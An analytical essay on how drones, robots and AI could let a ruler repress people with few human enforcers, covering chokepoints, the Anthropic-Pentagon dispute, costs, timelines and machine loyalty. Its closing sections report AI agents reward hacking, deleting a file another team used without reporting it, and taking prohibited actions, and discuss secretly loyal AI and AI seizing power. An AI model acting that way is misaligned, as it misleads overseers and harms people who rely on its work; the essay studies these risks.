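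Denying people access can penalise disobedience, but it cannot force them to obey. Suppose the full penalty would do someone harm D, a share q of it takes effect, and obeying would do them harm C. The person obeys only if qD is greater than C. If D is 100 and q is 30 per cent, qD is 30, so a debtor who owes 20 will pay. A man who rates the harm of going to war at 500 will stay away from the enlistment office even if the full penalty takes effect.

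A ruler could raise q by abolishing cash and raise D by blocking all of a person's purchases, including food. Relatives and neighbours would then buy food for that person, so the ruler would have to punish them too. Canada's rules already banned giving property to support the protests, though officials understood that nobody had lost access to an account merely for donating. Freezing the accounts of about 70 people had little effect on Canada's economy, but freezing the accounts of several million strikers would take customers away from shops and might lead everyone else to withdraw their savings.

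The cases suggest that denying people access reduces the force a ruler needs but cannot replace it. It seems to have worked best on debtors, who were scattered and could end the penalty by paying what they owed. It worked less well on Russian conscripts, who had far more to lose by obeying, and on Iranian women, who disobeyed in large numbers.

Even if denying people access to money and services makes only some of them obey, it weakens the check that human enforcers place on a ruler. If it makes 90 of every 100 people obey, the ruler needs officers or machines only for the other ten. A handpicked force too small to control the whole population might be large enough to control that tenth.

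## How many people automated force still needs, and who they are

The minimum enforcing group is the fewest people a ruler needs to impose his will by force. It is usually smaller than the total staff, because many employees do work that can wait until a crisis is over. Its size also differs from the number of people who could stop the force by refusing to take part.

Suppose a drone unit has a total staff of 300 but could get through a three-day crackdown with a minimum enforcing group of 20, as long as the drones were in good repair. One of the 20 is a communications officer who holds the codes that every drone needs before it can take off, and who could stop the whole operation by withholding them. If the ruler gives the codes to a second officer, neither officer can stop the drones alone.

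### How many enforcers rulers have used

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. It also had roughly 189,000 unofficial informers. The table compares the Stasi with some other forces and shows how many people each would need, at its own ratio, in a country of fifty million.

| Force | People per 1,000 inhabitants | In a country of 50 million |
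|---|---|---|
| Troops in South Korea's 1961 coup | 0.14 | 7,000 |
| US police | Slightly more than 2 | Just over 100,000 |
| US active-duty military | About 4 | 200,000 |
| Stasi, full-time staff | 5.5 | 275,000 |
| Stasi, including informers | 17 | 850,000 |
| Security forces in Northern Ireland's conflict | Up to 20 | 1,000,000 |

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea with about 3,500 troops out of an army of some 600,000. They only had to take the capital and deter other units from resisting. Afterwards the rest of the army and the police returned to work under him. If they had all refused, 3,500 men could not have governed the country.

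A ruler who wanted to rely only on machines would therefore have to replace far more people than a coup requires. Most of the Stasi's people watched, listened and kept files, which is the work software can most easily take over.

### How the number shrinks

Early military drones needed more people than the aircraft they replaced. The US Air Force calculated in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. Only two people controlled the Predator at any moment. The others included relief crews, mechanics and analysts who watched the video.

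Small drones need fewer people. In Ukraine, an attack drone usually has a crew of two to four. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit was using software from the company Swarmer to attack with three drones at once, which took three people instead of nine. In an American military exercise in 2021, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 flying and ground robots, and researchers from Oregon State University found that the supervisor's workload was excessive only about 3 per cent of the time. But the swarm was exploring a mock town, and its task did not include deciding whether to shoot at people.

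Software has also reduced the number of people who choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps, using a military data platform called the Maven Smart System, could match the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this largely in exercises, where no real enemy was trying to hide from it.

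These ratios leave out many of the people who keep the machines running. Suppose a ruler wants 100 drones over a city day and night. Each post needs about five people to cover every hour of the week, and the fleet needs 200 technicians.

| | One drone per pilot | 20 drones per pilot | 100 drones per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| Video analysts | 250 | 25 | 5 |
| Technicians | 200 | 200 | 200 |
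| Total staff | 950 | 250 | 210 |
| Pilots and analysts for a three-day crackdown | 300 | 20 | 4 |

The first improvement reduces the number of people needed by 700 and the second by only 40, because by then nearly everyone left is a technician. Reducing the total much further would require machines that repair other machines.

The last row assumes two crews working twelve-hour shifts and drones that recharge in automatic docks, as some police drones already do. Technicians would matter less over three days. If two drones broke down each day, 20 spares would keep the fleet at full strength for ten days without repairs. Four people could then run a short crackdown, though they would depend on earlier work by 200 others.

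A person can supervise 100 drones only if the drones make most of the decisions. If each drone needs a decision every 10 minutes and the operator takes 30 seconds to consider it, one operator can handle 20 drones. With 100 drones, the operator would have six seconds for each decision, less than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers said they often spent on a name from Lavender. The operator might be able to stop the whole fleet but could not judge each use of force.

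### Whether a small staff is less likely to refuse

Suppose an order fails if at least a tenth of the staff refuse it. That takes 1,000 refusals in a staff of 10,000, but only two in a staff of 20. The table shows how likely the order is to fail under three assumptions about why people refuse.

| | Staff of 10,000 | Staff of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing | Almost 0% | 26% |
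| Each person independently has a 15% chance of refusing | Almost 100% | 82% |
| There is a 10% chance that the order shocks everyone, and half then refuse; otherwise 1% refuse | 10% | 12% |

In the first row, about 500 of the 10,000 will refuse, and the number will almost never reach 1,000. In the staff of 20, two people may easily refuse by chance, so the ruler is safer with the large staff. In the second row, the large staff will almost certainly defeat the order, while the small staff will sometimes carry it out.

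Soldiers rarely decide independently whether to refuse an order, because they see the same crowd and watch what their comrades do. The third row accounts for this in a simple way, and the size of the staff then makes very little difference. If the order is shocking enough, a staff of either size will stop it from being carried out.

Having fewer people does not, then, by itself make refusal less likely to succeed, but it does let the ruler choose them more carefully. Suppose one person in ten would obey any order, and the ruler has a test that 90 per cent of these people pass, along with 10 per cent of everyone else. Half of those who pass once might still refuse an order. If the ruler accepts only candidates who pass three such tests, about 1 per cent of those he accepts might refuse. He would have to examine about 270 people to fill 20 posts this way, but about 135,000 to fill 10,000.

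If the unreliable 1 per cent always refuse and the others never do, the chance that at least two of the 20 refuse is about 2 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because someone who can deceive one interviewer may deceive all three, and loyal people can change their minds.

A small staff is also easier to pay and watch. The ruler can pay each person far more from the same budget, though the operators could use their power over him to demand higher pay. He could also assign every operator a full-time minder and house all their families where he could reach them.

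### Who could still stop the machines

A chokepoint is a task that automated force needs and people still perform, so those people could stop the force by refusing to do it. Whether they could use that power depends on how soon their refusal would take effect, what they know, and how easily the ruler could replace or coerce them.

| People | Could they stop the force in time? | Would they know what it was doing? | Could the ruler replace or coerce them? |
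|---|---|---|---|
| Repair crews | Rarely, since spares last for days or weeks | Usually | Yes, often within weeks |
| Power and network operators | Yes, unless the force has its own backup | Not always | Hard to replace quickly, easier to threaten |
| Chip and parts suppliers | No, stocks may last for months | Seldom | Foreign firms are hard to coerce, but rivals or smugglers may fill the gap |
| Software engineers | Only if they can reach the live system | Partly | Slowly, because newcomers must learn the code |
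| Cloud and model providers | Only if the force runs on their computers | Often not | Within months, if they have competitors |
| Commanders | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the ruler can pick them for loyalty |

Network operators can act fastest. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces in Ukraine were using without permission, which disrupted their communications at the front. Russia could not threaten SpaceX's engineers as it could people inside Russia, which is why a ruler using machines at home would prefer a domestic network. Power workers face a further difficulty if they cut the supply, because the force may have generators while nearby hospitals and homes lose power.

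Cloud companies may learn how a military is using their servers too late to stop it. In August 2025, newspapers reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

Parts suppliers often know even less. American export controls did not keep Nvidia computers out of the drones Russia was testing in Zaporizhzhia, and a company selling small civilian computers has little chance of tracing each one.

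Engineers can sometimes make their employer withdraw from a military project. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the American military programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google let its contract expire the following year, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

Chokepoints are much stronger when a force needs several groups than when it can choose between rivals. Suppose four groups each have an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing. If the force needs all four, the chance that at least one stops it is 94 per cent. If the groups are competing suppliers and the force needs only one, all four would have to refuse to supply it, and the chance of that is 6 per cent.

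### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model Claude without restrictions. Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of Defense used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contractors to permit any lawful use. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

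The company refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even when legal. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

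His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He said they might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to power them. Without proper oversight, he said, they could not be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Its refusal might therefore have ended once the technology and safeguards improved.

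Amodei said the department had threatened to drop the company, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force the restrictions out using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the department would be calling Claude both dangerous and essential. Anthropic was refusing to supply two uses but was not trying to stop the Pentagon from using other systems, and Amodei promised to help move the military's work to another provider without disrupting operations.

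On 27 February Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave those that already relied on them six months to do so (Xinhua, *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful*, 2026). Hegseth formalized the supply chain designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

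### What the supplier could and could not do

The Pentagon's case rested partly on fear that Anthropic might interfere. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cited the company's ability to alter its models. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which had made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Media reports linked the executive's question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

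Anthropic said in court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used Claude after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the company could not have stopped an operation as it happened, and might not have known about it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. A model provider can therefore still influence software it has already handed over, but that influence takes effect slowly.

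Replacing Claude took about seven months. In February the security association ASIS had relayed an estimate of at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure their data and check that the new models worked as expected. The 180-day period ended at the start of September. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all the work on Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC found in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

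Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious reason to describe the change as a success. But he admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several.

Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI from several independent providers to protect against coups. Having several providers may make it harder for one company to take control of the armed forces, but it also lets a government drop any company that objects, which weakens a refusal by any one of them. A refusal would have much more effect if the other providers refused the same uses.

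Seven months would be far too slow in a three-day crackdown. It could matter more to a ruler still building an automated force, especially if no other company had a comparable model. The dispute does not show what would happen if a provider shut down computers it controlled in the middle of an operation, or if its engineers disobeyed both the company and the government.

### Punishment for refusing

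Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she permanently barred the measures before her (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). Her ruling still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

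On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. That law covers the risk that somebody will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that Congress meant it to cover only hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motive.

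Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not restrictions that a contractor had stated openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers.

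On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A victory for Anthropic would make it safer for other companies to refuse, but the Pentagon would not have to buy from them.

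## What machine enforcement would cost and when it could arrive

A ruler who faces unrest can use force or give people some of what they want. If force becomes cheaper, he has less reason to give them anything.

### Repression, concession and democracy

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a country ruled by a rich elite. The poor can threaten a revolution, especially during a recession, when they have less to lose. In *Institutional Change and Democratization* (Acemoglu, 2013), the elite can prevent a revolution by repressing the poor, sharing some income with them, or introducing democracy. Sharing income costs the elite less than democracy, but they can stop once the threat has passed. Democracy makes a promise to keep sharing believable, because voters can then set the taxes themselves.

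Suppose the elite are a tenth of the population and receive $60 billion of a $100 billion national income. Suppose also that a 10 per cent tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would be enough to prevent a revolution. The elite would pay $6 billion and get $1 billion back, so they will repress if repression costs less than $5 billion.

If the poor don't trust the elite to keep paying, only democracy will satisfy them. Suppose voters would set the tax at 20 per cent, costing the elite $10 billion a year. The elite need to repress only when a revolution threatens. If that happens one year in four, they would spend up to $40 billion each time to avoid democracy, ignoring interest. In the model, the elite will pay more for repression in a more unequal country, because voters there would choose higher taxes.

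This model assumes that the army always obeys the elite. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*. Because of the guardianship dilemma, the elite must either pay soldiers an "efficiency wage" high enough to make a coup unattractive or accept the risk of one. The cost of human forces therefore includes paying for their loyalty.

In the example with the 10 per cent tax, suppose that soldiers would cost $4 billion in ordinary pay and equipment and another $3 billion in loyalty pay. The elite would share their income, because the tax would cost them $5 billion and repression would cost $7 billion. If machines could do the same work for $3 billion, and their operators demanded $1 billion for their loyalty, repression would cost only $4 billion and the elite would choose it instead. The poor would then get nothing, even though they were just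 as angry as before.

Cheap force could also change how people interpret a concession. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) distinguishes "tough" regimes, which can repress at no cost, "flexible" regimes, which can repress at some cost, and "weak" regimes, which cannot repress. If people can't tell a flexible regime from a weak one, they may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and revolt, so the elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Machines could turn a weak regime into a tough one, which never concedes anything in this model.

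In the model, the cost of repression is lost output, which includes more than the price of guards. Replacing guards with machines would not recover the income a country loses when its people strike or its trading partners impose sanctions. Better surveillance can also make concessions cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that such surveillance makes both repression and co-optation more precise and cost-effective. A ruler who knows who is organising a protest can arrest that person or offer them a job.

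### What a guard post costs

Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five people after allowing for leave, sick days and training. General Robots, a robotics newsletter, suggests that $30 an hour is a reasonable full cost for an American warehouse worker, including taxes and health care. At that rate the post costs about $263,000 a year, or nearly $53,000 per guard. Police officers with good pensions would cost more.

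Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates the hourly cost of a humanoid robot that can do a person's job, which no robot yet can. He assumes it costs $100,000, lasts three years, and needs repairs worth a third of its price each year. Running its AI might cost up to $10 an hour, bringing the total to about $18 an hour. Todd expects mass production to reduce the price to $10,000 or less and AI costs to become negligible within six years, which would bring the total below $1 an hour.

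The table adds some costs that Todd leaves out. It assumes that each post needs a second robot to cover charging and breakdowns, that one operator costing $30 an hour supervises 20 posts, and that each post loses one robot a year to attacks or accidents.

| Cost per hour of cover | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and repairs | $7.57 | $0.76 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
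| AI | $10.00 | $0.01 |
| Second robot | $7.57 | $0.76 |
| Share of an operator | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Replacing one lost robot a year | $11.42 | $1.14 |
| Total | $38.09 | $4.20 |

The expensive robot costs more than the guards, and the cheap one costs about a seventh as much. The next table varies one assumption at a time for the cheap robot.

| Change | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| AI still costs $10 an hour | $14 |
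| The post loses a robot every month | $17 |
| Operators earn ten times as much | $18 |
| The robot costs $100,000 | $28 |
| Every robot needs its own operator | $33 |

The cost depends most on supervision. Only the last change makes the robot more expensive than human guards, and it depends on how much of the job the robot can do by itself. The ruler can also afford to buy his operators' loyalty. He could pay them ten times a guard's wage and still save 40 per cent, not counting anything extra he would have paid guards to stay loyal.

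Protesters could raise the cost by destroying robots, and a $10 petrol bomb might be able to destroy a $10,000 robot. People may also be more willing to burn a machine than to attack a guard. Even so, each post would have to lose about two robots a month before guards became cheaper, and guards who faced attacks that often might demand more pay or desert. Protesters could also paint over cameras or jam radio links, which would cost the ruler less in equipment but could leave a post undefended when he needed it.

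Robots would save less money in poor countries, where wages are lower. If guards and operators cost only $3 an hour, the cheap robot comes to $2.85, and losing a second robot each year would make it more expensive than the guards. The ruler of a poor country would therefore have little reason to replace his guards unless he feared them or had to pay heavily for their loyalty.

### Today's prices

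Robots already sell for close to the prices in the cheaper column. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) puts the cheapest full-size models well under $20,000, though the best industrial ones still cost hundreds of thousands. Small robot dogs start at about $1,600, and the explosive drones that both sides fly in Ukraine often cost a few hundred dollars.

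AI costs have probably fallen too. Todd based his estimate of $10 an hour for AI on OpenAI's most expensive model in January 2025, and he expected AI to become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the AI would cost little more than $1 an hour by the end of 2026, and the total cost of his robot would fall from $18 to about $9 an hour.

AI Frontiers calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, excluding charging, repairs, supervision and losses. *The Sub-10-Dollar Hourly Wage*, from the investment bank William Blair, forecasts that humanoids could cost less than $10 an hour to operate by the early 2030s. RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* predicts less than $1 an hour before 2035. These forecasts are for ordinary jobs, where robots would not face deliberate attack.

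A robot that cannot do a guard's job saves no money, however cheap it is, so the date when machines could replace human enforcers depends mainly on the machines' abilities. Forecasts apply to three milestones: machines that do most surveillance and killing, machines that can arrest people and hold ground, and internal security with no human enforcers.

### Machines that watch and kill

A government that tolerated many mistakes could probably automate most surveillance and lethal force within a few years, since it would mainly be buying more of what already exists. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16 million drones in 2025, and that output was doubling roughly every three years. Factories also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, largely for inspection, security and surveillance. A ruler who wanted a million small drones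 would need only about 6 per cent of 2025 drone output, although many of the drones made that year would not suit his purpose.

Choosing targets without an operator is harder, but it is mostly a software problem, and software has been improving much faster than robot bodies.

### Machines that arrest people and hold ground

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who is relatively cautious about AI progress, expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks at roughly human speed, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His example is folding laundry, which is much easier than handcuffing someone who fights back.

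In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about what limits humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a far better sense of touch than robot hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most employers. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots.

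A police force would need far fewer robots. In a country of fifty million people with as many police per person as the United States, about 100,000 officers could fill 20,000 posts around the clock. Replacing them would take 40,000 robots, including spares. If the country needed as many security personnel per person as Northern Ireland did during its conflict, replacing them would take 400,000 robots.

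The world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. At 1.5 million a year, the smaller force would need less than 3 per cent of annual output and the larger one about 27 per cent. So one rich government could equip itself long before robots were common elsewhere, provided someone had built a robot that could do the job.

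A ruler might also accept a worse robot than a business would. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists safety around people as one of four obstacles to large-scale use, along with reliability, dexterity and cost. A factory owner can't use a robot that sometimes breaks a worker's arm, but a ruler might not mind one that did the same to protesters. Machines that can hold a square by hurting anyone who enters it could therefore be available to him well before machines that can make a careful arrest.

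### Why software may arrive first

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies almost immediately. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would probably run short first. Denain and Rivière calculate that current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went into them. They expect supply to at least quadruple by 2030.

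*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI can speed up research most where it can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and less where it must wait for slow experiments. Robots that must survive months of rain, dust and rough handling need a lot of slow testing. Six years ago, Lee wrote about small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere.

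If capable software arrives before capable robots, AI may direct human enforcers before machines replace them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. Such a police force would still depend on people who could refuse, but they would find it as hard as drone operators do to refuse unnoticed.

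### How a war could speed things up

In a war, a government can order factories to change what they make. Output of American fighter planes grew by 25 per cent a year before mobilisation in the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Denain and Rivière find that in the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the annual growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock could make output of four-legged robots double every five to eight months instead of every ten.

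Drone production can expand fastest because it doesn't need special factories. Early in the war in Ukraine, people built small attack drones in workshops, and production has since passed two million a year. The synthetic rubber industry is a less encouraging precedent for robot makers. The United States took four years to build it from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

Todd is more optimistic and thinks converted car factories might produce a billion humanoids a year within five years. He gets this figure by comparing the weight of the world's annual car production with the weight of a robot and assuming conversion would be half as efficient. He acknowledges that a particular part could run short. Denain and Rivière counted the parts and think even 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would require things to go unusually well. Their estimate is the better guide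 to the next few years, though it assumes ordinary engineers run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots.

Dictatorships may have a structural advantage that lets them expand physical industry faster than democracies, as Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* A war could also leave a government with surplus drones and trained operators, which it could transfer to the police.

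### Internal security with no human enforcers

Few people have tried to forecast when a ruler could manage without human enforcers. The best available evidence comes indirectly from forecasts about AI and the whole economy.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
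| Ajeya Cotra | 2026 | More likely than not within 10 years, AI that could sustain itself without people |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of what Kokotajlo expects, and a median of 2040 for full automation |
| Timothy B. Lee | 2026 | Less than a 10% chance of self-sustaining AI within 20 years, and a median of 50 years |

Patel, a podcaster, changed his mind in 2026 about how soon superintelligence could arrive. He says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Computers can also check many results in AI research, so he expects AI to become good at that research and then speed up its own development.

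Erdil and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disagree mainly about how far that process can go without more computing power or new data. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably produce a huge acceleration, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify confidence. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

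Cautious forecasters have also shortened their estimates. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil said he thought the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. That year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he also expected American economic growth to take at least 30 to 35 years to exceed 5 per cent, partly because AI was so poor at routine and physical tasks. Matthew Barnett, his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, expected it to take 10 to 15 years. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, only 14 years away, though this is a different measure.

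None of these forecasts estimates when a ruler could do without human enforcers. AI that outperforms every expert might design a good police robot, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them. Cotra's milestone, AI that can sustain itself, is harder to reach because the AI would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. A ruler could leave those jobs to people and automate only the use of force, so he might succeed years earlier.

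Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI itself might soon be able to seize power. If nobody slows AI development, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Such an AI might not obey the ruler, and it might not need police robots, since it could attack computer systems or persuade people to act for it.

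## Whether machines would be more loyal than people

A police robot could take its orders from the operator on duty, the ruler, the police force, the law or the company that built it. These orders can conflict, so a ruler who wants obedient machines needs them to obey him in particular.

### Loyal to whom?

Suppose a president has lost an election and orders armed drones to stop parliament from confirming the result. The operator on duty does not want to launch them.

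| Drones loyal to | What they do |
|---|---|
| The operator | Stay on the ground |
| The ruler | Take off without the operator and surround parliament |
| The institution | Wait for an order from the head of the police |
| The law | Stay on the ground, if their software can recognise that the order is illegal |
| The developer | Whatever the company has trained them to do |

Nearly all armed drones today belong in the first row, because a person steers them or picks their targets. Forethought points out that armed forces design their AI to follow instructions and rely on human operators to keep its use legal. Without those operators, whoever deploys the machines has to build judgment about what is legal into them or do without it.

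Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law and the institution. A dictator could demand it openly, while in a democracy it could come from a flawed command structure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president, whereas American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution.

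Even loyalty to one man is hard to define. The 2026 essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the questions of whether a loyal AI should obey its master's instructions or advance his interests, and what it should do when his wishes change. A bodyguard who has known a ruler for twenty years can tell when he is drunk or being threatened. A machine would need a rule for such cases, which the ruler would have to choose in advance.

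Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent master. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official or a foreign state could also be behind it. Once AI does most of the development of new AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty to its successors, and eventually to the systems that control weapons. An army that carefully tested its new robots might be looking for tampering that happened several generations of AI earlier.

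A hacker could take control of machines that have no loyalty to him. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designs most of a country's military systems, those systems may share software, and a few weaknesses could leave most of the force open to hacking. A flawed command structure is easier to notice than hacking or a secret loyalty, because anyone who can read the machines' specification can see whom they obey.

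### Why machines might be more reliable

Soldiers and police have refused to fire mainly because they had relatives in the crowd, feared a trial under the next government or thought the order was wrong. None of these reasons applies to a robot, so a ruler could expect machines to carry out many orders that people would refuse, although machines can fail him in other ways.

| Measure | People | Machines |
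|---|---|---|
| Obeying orders as meant | Usually understand what a superior wants, but may refuse | Have no conscience, but may do something nobody wanted |
| Resisting bribery or capture | Plotters must win people over individually or in units | Bribes are useless, but a hacker might redirect all of them |
| Independence of failures | The first defections often give a warning | Copies can fail together |
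| Verifiability | Nobody can safely rehearse a massacre to see who refuses | Engineers can simulate one thousands of times, but may miss hidden behaviour |
| Change over time | Loyalty shifts with pay, grievances and events | Behaviour can change in every machine at each update |

### Obeying orders as meant

A policeman ordered to clear a square knows that his commander does not want him to run over an ambulance crew. Developers often train AI by rewarding it for results, and it can learn to get the reward without doing what they intended, which is called reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

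The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. The table shows some of the results, four of which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
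| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A ruler's choice of supplier could therefore matter a lot. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. If the leading American companies refused to serve a dictator, he might have to use models like these, which anyone can download.

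Stricter orders reduce cheating by AI models, but not always. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that instructions against cheating, with explicit warnings, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. In four of the models, such instructions increased it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five of the leading models it tested, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them.

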